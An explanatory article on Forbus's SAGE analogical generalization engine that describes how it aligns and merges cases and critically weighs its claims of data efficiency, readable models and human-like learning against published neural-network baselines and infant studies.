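# Kenneth Forbus's SAGE: learning concepts by analogy from few examples

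## What is SAGE, and how does it learn a concept from examples?

Kenneth Forbus is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who has spent about four decades writing programs that reason by analogy, much of that time with the psychologist Dedre Gentner. His group's Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine, or SAGE, learns a concept (bird, bridge, the digit 7) by comparing examples one at a time and merging those whose parts are related in the same way. Forbus claims that this kind of learning needs far fewer examples than deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), produces models a person can read, and is closer to the way people learn.

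In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues published a long article on what machines would need in order to learn and think like people. In a commentary on it, *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people*, Forbus and Gentner (2017) agreed that deep learning systems "need vastly more examples than do people" and proposed analogy as the remedy. They cited a 2015 system that judged whether facts in a knowledge base were plausible. They wrote that it did so at state-of-the-art level and "with orders of magnitude fewer training examples", and that it could also explain its answers because it worked on explicit relations. They claimed that analogy in general provides "exactly the sort of rapid learning and reasoning that human cognition exhibits".

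Forbus (2024), in *Analogy as the Swiss Army Knife of Human-like Learning*, was more guarded about the number of examples. He wrote that analogical learning is data-efficient, "sometimes achieving state of the art performance" with far fewer examples than statistical models need, citing the same 2015 system. He described the models as inspectable, meaning that a system can communicate them to others and perhaps debug them itself. He also called the learning incremental, since each example adds to the model as it arrives and the model can be used at any point. Gentner and Forbus (2025) wrote without qualification that analogical learning is "more data-efficient than deep learning" and that its models are "easily understood". They made a weaker claim about likeness to people than in 2017, namely that models of human analogy "can lead to more humanlike AI systems".

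So the first claim has a weak form, which covers some tasks, and a general form, and a good result on one task supports only the weak form. The third claim depends on the hypothesis that analogical reasoning and learning are central to human cognition, which Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) treat as the basis of the whole programme. The reasons to expect the claims to hold come from what the programs do.

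### Aligning two cases

SAGE is based on structure mapping, a theory of analogy that Gentner published in 1983. The theory applies to cases, each of which describes one example as a set of statements about entities, their attributes (properties of a single entity) and the relations between them. According to Gentner, an analogy aligns two cases by the relations they share, no matter how different their entities look.

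Gentner and Forbus illustrate this with a comparison from physics teaching. In the first case, called the base, a pipe joins a large beaker to a small vial. The greater pressure in the beaker causes water to flow to the vial. In the second case, called the target, a metal bar joins some warm coffee to an ice cube. The coffee has the higher temperature, and heat flows along the bar to the ice. The target contains no statement about why the heat flows.

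Both cases contain a "flow" relation with four places: what flows, from where, to where, and through what. If the two flow relations match, the things that fill the same place in each must also match. Gentner calls this constraint parallel connectivity. Here it matches water with heat, the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, and the pipe with the bar. A second constraint, one-to-one correspondence, allows each item in one case to match at most one item in the other. Water therefore cannot match coffee, even though both are liquids, because water already matches heat and the coffee already matches the beaker.

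The beaker exceeds the vial in both pressure and diameter, so either "greater than" statement could still pair with the one about temperature. The theory resolves this with systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. Pressure pairs with temperature because the difference in pressure causes the water to flow, while the difference in diameter isn't connected to any other relation. The causal link in the water case then has no counterpart in the heat case, and the analogy carries it over as a conjecture that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. Gentner and Forbus call such a conjecture a candidate inference, because nothing guarantees that it is true.

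Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues explain in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (2017) that the theory lets different dimensions, such as pressure and temperature, match when a larger structure supports the pairing. By default, however, it requires relations such as "flow" or "cause" to be identical. How well two descriptions match therefore depends largely on whether they use the same vocabulary.

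A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) carries out the alignment. Forbus, Gentner and Brian Falkenhainer first published it in 1986. It works in three stages.

1. SME pairs every statement in the base with every statement in the target that has the same predicate (the same relation or attribute), and then pairs their arguments. It does not yet ask whether the pairings agree with one another, so at this point both pressure and diameter go with temperature.
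2. The program marks the pairings that contradict each other and gathers the rest into kernels, clusters that are each consistent within themselves. Every pairing has a score and passes some of it down to the pairings among its arguments. Deep, connected structures thereby collect more than isolated matches do, which is how SME implements systematicity.
3. SME takes the kernel with the highest score and adds other kernels one by one, leaving out any that conflict with what it has already accepted.

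SME produces up to three mappings, each with a list of correspondences, a set of candidate inferences and a similarity score for the two cases. SAGE uses the score and the correspondences. Finding the best possible alignment is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every large input. In the third stage, SME therefore takes a shortcut and never revises an earlier choice. Its running time grows at worst with n² log n, where n is the number of items in a case, but it may miss the best mapping.

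### Finding something to compare with

Running SME against everything in memory would still be slow, so the group's retrieval program, MAC/FAC (for "many are called but few are chosen"), works in two stages. *Human-like Sketch Object Recognition via Analogical Learning* (Chen, Rabkina and colleagues, 2019) describes them in the form that SAGE uses. The program keeps a content vector for each stored case, which lists how often each predicate occurs in it. For each stored case, the MAC stage multiplies its count for each predicate by the new case's count and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is quick to compute and roughly predicts SME's score. The three best cases go on to the FAC stage, where SME compares each one fully with the new case. The program keeps the best one, or more if the scores are very close.

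The vectors record which predicates occur but not who does what to whom, so "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Fido" have the same content vector. A stored case with the right structure can therefore score lower than three others that merely share more vocabulary with the new case, and SME will then never compare it with the new case. Forbus and colleagues see this as evidence for the model as psychology, since people too are often reminded of things that are only superficially alike and reject them on a second look. For a learning program, it means that retrieval only approximates finding the most similar item.

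Many of the cases in the group's experiments come from CogSketch, its program for understanding drawings. CogSketch divides the ink into shapes and edges and computes qualitative relations between them, such as above, touching or inside. This turns the drawing into a set of statements that SME can align.

### Merging examples into a concept

SAGE keeps a generalization pool for each concept. The pool starts empty and can hold generalizations, which are merged cases, and outliers, which are single examples that were not similar enough to anything else. Each training example has a label that determines which pool it enters. Chen and colleagues describe the next steps as follows.

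1. MAC/FAC retrieves the item in the pool that is most similar to the new example.
2. SAGE compares the similarity score with the assimilation threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses beforehand.
3. If the score is too low, or the pool has nothing to retrieve, SAGE stores the example as an outlier.
4. If the score is high enough and the retrieved item is an outlier, SAGE merges the two into a new generalization. If the item is already a generalization, SAGE adds the example to it.
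5. Wherever the mapping pairs two different entities, SAGE replaces both with a new symbol. It keeps the statements that the two cases share and also those that only one of them contains.
6. SAGE updates the frequency of each statement, meaning the share of the merged examples that contained a matching statement. After a first merge this is 1.0 for a shared statement and 0.5 for any other.
7. Statements whose frequency has dropped below a second threshold, the probability cutoff, eventually disappear.

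The new symbol in step 5 names an arbitrary individual whose characteristics all come from the statements in the generalization. Liang and Forbus (2015), in *Learning Plausible Inferences from Semantic Web Knowledge*, say explicitly that it is not a variable in a logical rule, an "x" that can stand for anything. A generalization is therefore a case like any other, with frequencies attached, and MAC/FAC and SME can process it just as they would a raw example.

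SAGE uses the same parts to classify an unlabelled example. MAC/FAC searches all the pools together for the best match, and SAGE gives the example the label of the pool that contains it. The procedure does not check whether the example has any feature that the concept requires.

Chen and colleagues compare SAGE to k-means with outliers. In k-means, a standard technique for sorting data points into clusters, the user first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. SAGE instead derives the number of clusters from the data. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch merge into a generalization that a person would recognise as "songbird". A stork is too different and stays an outlier until a heron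 and an egret arrive, when the three form a second generalization of tall, long-legged birds. The concept "bird" is then a disjunction that covers anything similar to either generalization.

SAGE doesn't require k, the number of clusters, to be set in advance, but its assimilation threshold plays much of the same role. A higher threshold splits the same examples into more clusters, and a lower one groups them into fewer. SAGE also differs from k-means in that it sees each example only once, and the published procedure has no step for removing an example from a generalization. An unlucky early merge therefore stays, whereas k-means can move a point to another cluster on the next round.

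### A worked example

SME's raw score grows with the size of the cases, because larger descriptions offer more to match. SAGE therefore needs a normalised score before it can apply one threshold to all comparisons. Liang and Forbus divide the raw score S by the mean of the two self-scores, the scores that each case gets when SME matches it against itself:

NSIM(base, target) = S(base, target) ÷ ½ [S(base, base) + S(target, target)]

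In an example with invented numbers, two cases have self-scores of 10 and 8, and the match between them scores 7.2. The mean of the self-scores is 9, so NSIM is 7.2 ÷ 9 = 0.8. SAGE merges the two cases if the assimilation threshold is 0.7, but keeps them separate if it is 0.9, the value Chen and colleagues used for sketches.

These two cases could never merge at a threshold of 0.9. A mapping covers only part of each case, as Liang and Forbus point out, so its score cannot exceed the smaller self-score. Even if the second case were fully contained in the first, NSIM would reach only 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Under a strict threshold, two descriptions must be nearly equal in size as well as similar in structure to merge, so a sketch with much more detail than the others will end up as an outlier, whatever it depicts.

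Liang and Forbus illustrate the frequencies with cats. Suppose SAGE stores a black cat and is then given a grey cat similar enough to merge with it. The statement that the animal is a cat now has a frequency of 1.0, while "its colour is black" and "its colour is grey" each have a frequency of 1/2. Both colours are attached to a single new symbol that stands for the two animals. Adding a second grey cat lowers the frequency of black to 1/3 and raises that of grey to 2/3. The generalization accurately records the examples so far, even though no actual cat could be both black and grey at once.

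*Modeling Learning of Relational Abstractions via Structural Alignment* (Kandaswamy and Forbus, 2012) gives 0.2 as the usual cutoff, and SAGE deletes any statement whose share of the examples falls below it. If all further cats are grey, the share of "black" is 1/4 after four cats and 1/5 after five, which is exactly the cutoff, so the statement stays. The sixth cat lowers the share to 1/6, about 0.17, and SAGE deletes the statement.

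A statement that first appears in the Nth example enters the generalization with a frequency of 1/N. From the sixth example on, that is below the cutoff of 0.2, so if the program applies the cutoff after every merge, no new feature can stay in the generalization. If the seventh cat is also black, two of the seven cats are black, a share of 0.29, which is above the cutoff. But the count for the first black cat has been deleted, so the colour re-enters at 1/7, which is below it. Chen and colleagues' word "eventually" suggests that deletion may happen later, which would weaken the effect. Kandaswamy and Forbus explain the frequencies with a generalization about swans in which "white" has a frequency of 0.999 and "black" 0.001, though their default cutoff would have deleted "black".

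### From SEQL to SAGE

SAGE's ancestor is SEQL, a program that Skorstad, Gentner and Medin (1988) introduced in *Abstraction Processes During Concept Learning* to try out different theories of how people abstract a concept from a sequence of examples. SEQL could store every example without generalizing, combine all the examples into a single generalization, or follow one of several mixed strategies.

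*SEQL* (Kuehne, Forbus and colleagues, 2000) used a mixed strategy much like SAGE's, with a list of generalizations, a list of unmerged examples and a threshold. It differed from SAGE in two main ways. When SEQL merged two cases, it kept only the overlap, so a detail missing from even one example was permanently lost. It also had no retrieval step, so it went through its generalizations from largest to smallest and merged the new example with the first one that passed the threshold, even if a later one matched better.

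Kuehne and colleagues also showed that SEQL's groupings depend heavily on the threshold. They gave SEQL eight sets of five short stories, each set in all 120 orders, at 14 threshold values. Most runs below 0.85 put all five stories into one group, while every story stayed separate above 0.99. Groupings by shared causal structure, which the theory predicts, were most common only between those values.

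The program next gained frequencies, before it was renamed SAGE. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) still used the name "SEQL" for a program that built probabilistic generalizations. A companion paper from the same year, *Combining progressive alignment and near-misses to learn concepts from sketches* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010), called it SAGE, "an evolutionary improvement over SEQL". Both papers add a test for required features, which plain SAGE lacks. The program compares an arch, for example, with a near-miss, a structure that is almost an arch, and treats the differences as possible conditions for membership. By 2012, Kandaswamy and Forbus defined SAGE as SEQL plus probabilities and analogical retrieval, the form used in most of the later experiments.

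The formula for normalising the score also changed between papers. Kuehne and colleagues (2000) divided the raw score by the self-score of the stored description, Kandaswamy and Forbus (2012) by the larger of the two self-scores, and Liang and Forbus (2015) by the mean of the two. The invented pair above has self-scores of 10 and 8 and a match score of 7.2. Its normalised score is 0.72 or 0.9 under the 2000 formula, depending on which case was stored first, 0.72 under the 2012 formula, and 0.8 under the 2015 formula. At a threshold of 0.75, the two cases would merge under the 2015 formula but not under the 2012 formula, so thresholds in papers from different years are not directly comparable.

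## Does SAGE need fewer examples than a deep network?

A learner is more data-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. An experimenter can compare two learners by training both on the same examples and comparing their accuracy, or by training both to the same accuracy and counting the examples each needed. Some of the experiments that Forbus's group cites for its claim make this comparison better than others, and they differ in what they count as an example.

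### SLogAn: few labels and a large knowledge base

The 2015 system that Forbus and Gentner credited with "orders of magnitude fewer training examples" is SLogAn (structured logistic regression with analogical generalization). Liang and Forbus built it for triplet classification. Knowledge bases such as Freebase store facts as triplets of two entities and the relation between them. The program must accept true triplets, such as "Obama nationality USA", and reject false ones, such as "Obama nationality Kenya".

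For each relation, Liang and Forbus drew ten true triplets at random and made ten false ones by replacing the second entity with a wrong one. SLogAn then learned in three steps.

1. A bare triplet offers almost nothing to align, so the program built a case around each one. It searched the knowledge base for chains of other facts linking the two entities, and put the facts on those chains into the case.
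2. SAGE merged the true cases into a single generalization and then added the false ones, so that the generalization also contained facts that count against the relation.
3. Logistic regression, a standard way of turning weighted evidence into a probability, gave each fact in the generalization a weight. The weight started at the fact's frequency, and training adjusted it until true cases scored high and false ones low. The estimated probability that a triplet is true is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s is SME's similarity score under those weights.

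Liang and Forbus tested SLogAn on two public collections, WordNet11 (eleven relations between word meanings) and Freebase13 (thirteen relations, such as nationality and profession). It classified 75.3% of the WordNet11 test triplets correctly and 85.3% of the Freebase13 ones, where guessing would give 50%. None of the six other systems in the comparison, whose scores date from 2014, beat SLogAn on both collections. TransH had the highest score of the six on WordNet11, 78.8%, but scored 83.3% on Freebase13. The Neural Tensor Network had the highest on Freebase13, 87.1%, but scored only 70.4% on WordNet11.

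The rival systems represent entities as vectors of numbers and train on every triplet in the collection. For WordNet11, they used 112,581 true triplets, compared with SLogAn's 110, so "orders of magnitude" is accurate by this count.

However, SLogAn searched for its cases in the same full training set, which had 112,581 triplets for WordNet11 and 316,232 for Freebase13. In one of the paper's examples, SLogAn judged that Taufa'ahau Tupou IV, a king of Tonga, was ethnically Tongan because one of his parents was, and because another person of the same nationality was too. Both reasons rest on other "ethnicity" triplets in the training set, and the search is not limited to the ten used as labelled examples. When the search finds no path between two entities, the method has little evidence to use. Its accuracy on WordNet11's "similar to" relation was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

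Liang and Forbus also used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training and what score a triplet needs to count as true. For WordNet11, this set has 2,609 triplets, about twelve times as many as the 220 true and false ones used for training. SLogAn needed few labelled examples to learn how to weigh evidence, but it needed a great deal of data to find the evidence. This is useful to someone who already has a large knowledge base, but it does not show that the program could learn from a small one. Testing that would require shrinking the knowledge base along with the number of labels.

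### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Chen and colleagues (2019) trained SAGE on random subsets of the training images, three of each size, and tested it on all the test images. It averaged 54.9% accuracy with 10 images per digit, 76.24% with 100 and 85.03% with 500. For comparison, they gave results for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network (one that scans images with learned filters) from 1998. It reached 98.3% with 1,500 images per digit and 99.2% with 6,000, both after 20 passes through the data.

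SAGE used 500 images per digit, a twelfth of LeNet-5's 6,000, but it also made almost 19 times as many mistakes, so the ratio doesn't measure efficiency. In *Hybrid primal sketch*, Forbus, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that using more than 500 images per digit did not substantially improve SAGE's accuracy, and they suggest that a better way of describing the digits might. With the descriptions they used, SAGE may not be able to reach 98% with any number of examples.

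The case for SAGE on MNIST therefore depends on how well a network learns from equally small training sets. Chen and colleagues wrote that they could not get LeNet-5 above chance, about 10% for ten digits, with fewer than 1,000 images per digit. Forbus and his co-authors repeated this claim in 2025 as evidence that analogical learning is data-efficient.

Results from researchers with no stake in the comparison contradict it. These researchers work on dataset distillation. They try to compress a large training set into a few artificial examples, and they need ordinary small training sets as a baseline. In *Flexible Dataset Distillation*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2020) trained LeNet networks on small random sets of real MNIST images and averaged the accuracy of 20 networks at each set size.

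| Images per digit | SAGE, as reported by Chen and colleagues | LeNet, as reported by Bohdal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 48.35% |
| 2 | – | 62.60% |
| 5 | – | 75.07% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 82.06% |
| 20 | – | 85.95% |
| 50 | – | 92.10% |
| 100 | 76.24% | – |
| 500 | 85.03% | – |

The network did about as well with 5 images per digit as SAGE did with 100, and slightly better with 20 than SAGE did with 500. On this dataset, SAGE needed more examples than the network. It needed at least 5 times as many to reach 55% and at least 25 times as many to reach 85%.

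Bohdal and colleagues chose the number of training steps by checking accuracy on held-out labelled images, which these counts don't include. SAGE also benefited from extra data, since Chen and colleagues used pilot data to tune the program that divides a drawing into parts. The network also keeps its advantage with much shorter training. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) limited a LeNet to five passes through 10 random images per digit, and at its best settings it still averaged 68.6%. With the same number of images, they got 71.5% from nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. This method needs no repeated passes, and it too beat SAGE's 54.9%.

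Chen and colleagues describe the layers of their network but not how they trained it on the small sets, so the reason for its failure is uncertain. It may have updated its weights too few times. A network normally updates them after each batch of images. With 50 images per batch, 20 passes through 100 images give 40 updates, while 20 passes through 60,000 give 24,000. Bohdal and colleagues avoided this problem by trying different numbers of updates, up to 1,000 or more.

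Chen and colleagues themselves cite a result that supports the same conclusion. In 2017, Dai and Zhou had a program learn a dictionary of 200 pen strokes, described MNIST digits in terms of those strokes, and gave the descriptions to a simple linear classifier. It reached 97% accuracy on a sample of 100 images per digit, training on 80 of them at a time. The dictionary was learned in a separate stage, so those 80 images don't account for all the learning. Chen and colleagues took the result as evidence that good descriptions matter more than thousands of examples. This is plausible, but it attributes the result to the descriptions rather than to analogy.

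### Colouring-book drawings

The group's best evidence comes from its own dataset, Coloring Book Objects, on which every program learned from the same few images. Chen and colleagues collected ten drawings for each of 19 kinds of animals and everyday objects. The drawings range from realistic to cartoonish, some show the front and others the side, and some of the animals wear hats. In each of ten rounds, a program trains on nine drawings per category and classifies the tenth. In the 2019 experiment, SAGE got 29.47% right, while LeNet-5 got 5.26%, the same as guessing.

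Chen, Forbus and colleagues improved on this with a system called PHAL, described in *Sketch Recognition via Part-based Hierarchical Analogical Learning* (2023). PHAL divides a drawing into three levels, from the outside in, instead of describing it in one large case. In a drawing of an aeroplane, level 1 is the outline, level 2 contains the fuselage and wings, and level 3 the windshield. Each part becomes its own small case, listing the part's properties, those of nearby parts and their relative positions. Every category has three generalization pools, one per level. Each drawing adds at least one case to each pool, so nine drawings yield at least 27 cases.

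To classify a new drawing, PHAL first matches its level-1 parts against the level-1 pools of all 19 categories and keeps the ten categories with the highest average scores. It compares the level-2 parts with only those ten categories and keeps five, then compares the level-3 parts with those five and keeps three. For each remaining category, it multiplies the average score at each level by the number of different stored items that the parts retrieved, and adds the three products. This favours a category in which different parts, such as the left and right wings, match different items.

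PHAL's authors also tested ResNet50, a much deeper convolutional network, both trained from scratch and pretrained on other images. If each of the 190 drawings served once as a test item, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Program | Correct out of 190 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 10 | 5.26% |
| ResNet50, from scratch | 20 | 10.53% |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 40 | 21.05% |
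| SAGE | 56 | 29.47% |
| PHAL | 71 | 37.37% |

With so few drawings, chance could shift the higher scores by six or seven percentage points in either direction. That is not enough to explain PHAL's 16-point lead over the pretrained network, but plain SAGE's 8-point lead is less certain.

This is evidence that analogical learning can beat a network trained on the same examples, but it comes from one small dataset, and the group that built the dataset also trained the networks. The MNIST result gives some reason to doubt the chance-level score for LeNet-5. The ResNet50 baselines are stronger, though the paper does not mention data augmentation for them. Adding shifted, flipped or distorted copies of the training images in this way is common when images are scarce.

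Whether those copies count as further examples depends partly on how "example" is defined. Chen and colleagues (2019) counted them. Their figure of 420,000 training examples for one MNIST network consists of the 60,000 original images and six deformed versions of each. But nobody has to draw or label the copies. If the point of data efficiency is to spare people that work, a fair test should let the network train on them.

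### Similar accuracy in one pass

PHAL's other test used the TU Berlin dataset, which contains 80 sketches for each of 250 categories. Chen and colleagues (2023) followed the standard split of 64 training sketches and 16 test sketches per category. PHAL got 69.85% right and ResNet 69.35%, a difference of about 20 out of 4,000 test sketches. Sketch-a-Net, a network designed for sketches, reached 77.95%. The researchers who created the dataset reported that people get 73% right.

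This result shows that PHAL can match a deep network, but PHAL trained on the full 16,000 sketches, so the result doesn't show that it can do so with fewer examples. The dataset would have allowed such a test, and its creators had already published accuracies for smaller training sets. Chen and colleagues (2019) quote those figures for a support vector machine, a standard classifier from before the deep-learning era, which got about 31% with 10 sketches per category and 55% with 80. Measuring PHAL and a well-trained network across a similar range of training-set sizes would answer the question directly.

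The PHAL paper emphasises instead that the system went through the training data only once and needed only a single ordinary processor to learn. These are savings in computation rather than examples, since a network that makes fifty passes through 64 sketches still needs only 64 sketches. SAGE can do without a second pass because its pools keep what it learned from earlier examples.

The group's work on photographs also compares the number of passes through the training data, not the number of images needed. Forbus and colleagues (2025) summarise an experiment on visual relation detection, in which a program has to recognise relations such as "wears" between the objects in a picture. The dataset has 5,000 images, 100 kinds of objects and 70 relations. The usual score is recall@50, the percentage of true relations that appear among a program's 50 highest-ranked guesses. When the program received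 the correct objects and their positions, analogical learning scored 52.38, in the middle of the range for earlier systems. When a pretrained neural network had to find the objects first, the score was 16.12. The deep-learning systems needed between 7 and 30 passes, and the analogical learner needed one.

### Words taught to a simulated robot

In *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition*, Mohan and Klenk (2022) of the Palo Alto Research Center added SAGE's methods to Soar, a long-established framework for building intelligent agents. This is not a fully independent test of SAGE, because Klenk had earlier published with Forbus. Their agent, AILEEN, controls a simulated robot at a table with coloured blocks, and a teacher gives it examples one at a time. For example, the teacher might show it a green cone together with the words "green cone". AILEEN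 stores the example only if it cannot yet make sense of the phrase.

After 15 lessons, the agent made no mistakes when asked whether a named object was on the table, even with other objects around it. The lessons covered five colours and four shapes, and the scores are averages over ten trials (Mohan, Klenk and colleagues, 2020, *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory for Newellian Cognitive Architectures*). Each lesson names at most one colour and one shape, so 15 lessons provide at most 30 examples for nine words, or about three per word.

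That is very few, but the agent had little to learn about colours and shapes. A neural network pretrained on 12,000 images already identified the four shapes almost without error, and another routine did the same for the five colours. To learn "cone", AILEEN only had to connect the word with a symbol that its vision system already produced. Spatial words such as "left of" were harder, because the agent had to learn that the colours and shapes of the two objects do not matter. It still learned these words quickly, but its test scores never became perfect. Mohan and Klenk attribute the remaining errors to objects that bumped into each other and moved in the simulation.

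The experiments did not compare SAGE with a neural network, so they cannot show which needs fewer examples. Mohan and colleagues note that AILEEN learned "move left of" and "move above" as separate concepts, although it already knew the spatial words. It therefore needs new demonstrations for each combination, so SAGE can need more examples than a learner that could combine "move" with any spatial word it knew.

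### Pretrained models

Pretraining doubled ResNet50's accuracy on the colouring-book drawings without using any more drawings from the collection. Whether the pretraining images should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. An artist who wants a program to recognise a new symbol cares only about how many times they have to draw it, so for them the earlier images don't matter. If the comparison is meant to test whether analogy is a more efficient way to learn, those images should count, but so should everything SAGE has before its first example, such as SLogAn's knowledge base, AILEEN's vision network and the rules by which CogSketch describes shapes. Comparisons with people raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues (2019) cite a finding that eleven-year-olds need fewer than 150 examples to learn a new symbol, but those children already have eleven years of visual experience.

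Large vision-language models, pretrained on images and text, are a much stronger rival than ResNet50. A user can put a few labelled pictures into the prompt and ask for the label of another, without further training. Forbus and colleagues (2025) object that such models need massive amounts of training data and sometimes describe things that are not there. They also compared several of these models with their own system on working out which organism eats which in 490 food-web diagrams.

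Their system scored 56.0% on F1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the true relations it found. GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 76.7%. When the researchers added their system's answers to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 75.9%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose only to 77.3%. The results show that explicit analysis of a diagram can help a pretrained model. They do not measure how many examples either approach needs, because the system linked arrows to nearby organisms by fixed rules, without learning through SAGE, and the models received no worked examples.

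Testing a pretrained model on the colouring-book drawings would not show whether SAGE needs fewer examples either. The drawings have been online since 2019, so they may be in the model's pretraining data. Even if they are not, a model that can already name a mitten or a pencil needs no examples of one, so its score would reflect its earlier training. A better test would use newly invented symbols and give SAGE and the pretrained model the same few drawings.

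## Can people read what SAGE learns, and does it learn as they do?

A SAGE model consists of statements with frequencies attached, so anyone who knows the vocabulary can read it line by line. Forbus gives the example of part of a generalization from PHAL, the three-level sketch recogniser. It comes from level 2 of the aeroplane category, the level of wings and fuselage.

| Statement | Frequency | Meaning |
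|---|---|---|
| (areaTiny PG1) | 1.0 | The part is tiny compared with the whole drawing |
| (curvedCycle PG1) | 0.75 | Its closed outline is curved |
| (ellipseShape PG1) | 0.75 | It is roughly an ellipse |
| (above PG1 PG2) | 1.0 | It lies above a second part |
| (above PG1 PG3) | 0.5 | It lies above a third part |

PG1, PG2 and PG3 are symbols that SAGE created when it merged the examples. A reader can't tell from the list which part of an aeroplane PG1 is. In the PHAL paper, Chen and colleagues (2023) print a similar list next to a drawing with the upper wing in red, and much of the explanation comes from the drawing. The frequencies also don't show how features combine. If SAGE merged four parts into this generalization, which would fit the numbers, three were curved and three were elliptical, but they may not have been the same three.

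The upper wing's generalization is one of 36 in the level-2 aeroplane pool, which also holds 19 outliers. The level-1 bicycle pool holds 41 generalizations and 26 outliers. The TU Berlin model has three pools for each of its 250 categories, or 750 in all. Nobody could read these pools and predict how PHAL will label a new drawing, because they would have to work out which stored item each part retrieves from every competing pool, how well SME scores each match, and which categories survive each level. After a mistake, though, a person can look up the items that matched and see which statements they shared with the drawing.

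### Reasons for a single answer

SLogAn, the system that judges facts in a knowledge base, can show the main reasons for a single answer, which are easier to understand than a whole model. It scores each chain of facts between the two entities by the average weight of its facts, then prints the three chains with the largest scores, positive or negative. Liang and Forbus also penalised large weights during training, to leave a few strong reasons instead of many weak ones.

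As described above, SLogAn concluded that Taufa'ahau Tupou IV was ethnically Tongan from the ethnicity of a parent and a compatriot. The program prints three chains, but the first two amount to the same reason, since in one Viliami Tungi Mailefihi is his parent and in the other he is Viliami's child. The third goes through the compatriot, George Tupou I. A reader can see that the parent's ethnicity is good evidence and that the compatriot's is much weaker. SLogAn also concludes that Vuk Karadžić belonged to the Serbian Orthodox Church, and each of its three chains relies on the religion of one other Serb, so a reader who distrusts that kind of inference knows to check the answer.

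The program outputs a list of bare triplets. The fluent version in the paper, which begins "I believe Taufa'ahau Tupou IV's ethnicity is Tongan", is a comment that Liang and Forbus wrote by hand. They had not yet built the component that would generate such sentences. The three chains are only part of the calculation, because the estimated probability depends on SME's score for the whole match.

Liang and Forbus expect such explanations to convince users when the system is right and to alert them when it is wrong, but they did not test this. Neither their paper nor the PHAL paper reports a study in which users read a learned model, corrected it or predicted its answers. The overviews by Forbus (2024) and Gentner and Forbus (2025) don't mention one either. So the evidence for "easily understood" consists of examples that the researchers picked and, in SLogAn's case, translated.

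### Seven-month-olds and made-up sentences

The evidence that SAGE learns as people do comes mostly from simulations of experiments with children. The earliest is of a 1999 study by the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues. They played seven-month-old infants 16 "sentences" of three nonsense syllables, three times each. For some infants every sentence had the pattern ABA, as in "de-di-de", and for others ABB, as in "de-di-di". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and paid more attention to those that broke the familiar pattern.

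Marcus and colleagues argued that statistics about which syllable follows which could not have helped the infants, since the test syllables were new. They concluded that the infants must have learned a rule with variables, for instance that the third syllable repeats the first, whatever the first is. McClelland and Plaut replied that the data might be compatible with statistical learning. In *Modeling infant learning via symbolic structural alignment*, Kuehne, Gentner and Forbus (2000) offered a third explanation, in which the infants compare sentences and keep what the sentences have in common.

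The researchers described each syllable by twelve phonetic features and recorded the order of the syllables. The program MAGI then compared the syllables within each sentence and added statements about which were similar and which differed. SEQL, SAGE's predecessor, received each of the 16 sentences once, with a threshold of 0.85. Because the syllables varied, their features gradually dropped out of the generalization, while the statement that the first and third syllables were similar remained.

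After ABA training, new ABA sentences scored 0.66 and 0.69 when matched against the generalization, and new ABB sentences scored 0.49 and 0.46. After ABB training the gap was wider, about 0.76 against 0.34. Sentences with the wrong pattern also produced candidate inferences that conflicted with what the infant would hear, and Kuehne and her co-authors assumed that such conflicts take extra time to process. The gap remained when they altered one phonetic feature in every sentence. A rival neural network by Jeffrey Elman had needed 50,000 training trials on the syllables and feedback that the infants never got.

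SEQL did this without variables, but MAGI had already done the hard part of the task by marking the first and third syllables as similar in every description. SEQL then only had to retain a statement that all 16 descriptions share. The modellers defend building in this detection by citing evidence that infants and other primates can detect identity. In a review of neural-network models of the same experiment, Alhama and Zuidema (2019) note that several of these also have a built-in repetition detector. Some of the other networks they review reproduce the result without one, though with problems of their own. Fitting this experiment is therefore only weak evidence for analogy over other mechanisms.

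It is also no longer clear that the effect being modeled exists. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original stimuli on 96 infants in four laboratories and found no difference in looking time. Visser and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence that there was no overall effect, and no evidence of rule learning in 30 of their 31 samples.

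Infants may still be able to learn the pattern, since dozens of earlier studies reported the effect and looking times are an indirect measure. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, warn that infant methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve. But the simulation learned the pattern in every run, which now seems more reliable than infants are. Gentner and Forbus still cited it as a success in 2025. A modeller could restore the fit by assuming that many infants fail to notice the repeated syllable. The same program could then fit either result, depending on what the modeller puts into the descriptions.

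### Learning within one session

SAGE is meant to model concepts that people build up over a long time and keep. To explain how children improve within a single experiment, the group developed SageWM, a version for working memory. It differs from SAGE in three ways:

1. It has no MAC/FAC stage to pick out a few candidates, so SME can compare a new example with every item in the pool.
2. It makes these comparisons one after another, starting with the most recent item.
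3. The pool can hold only a few items.

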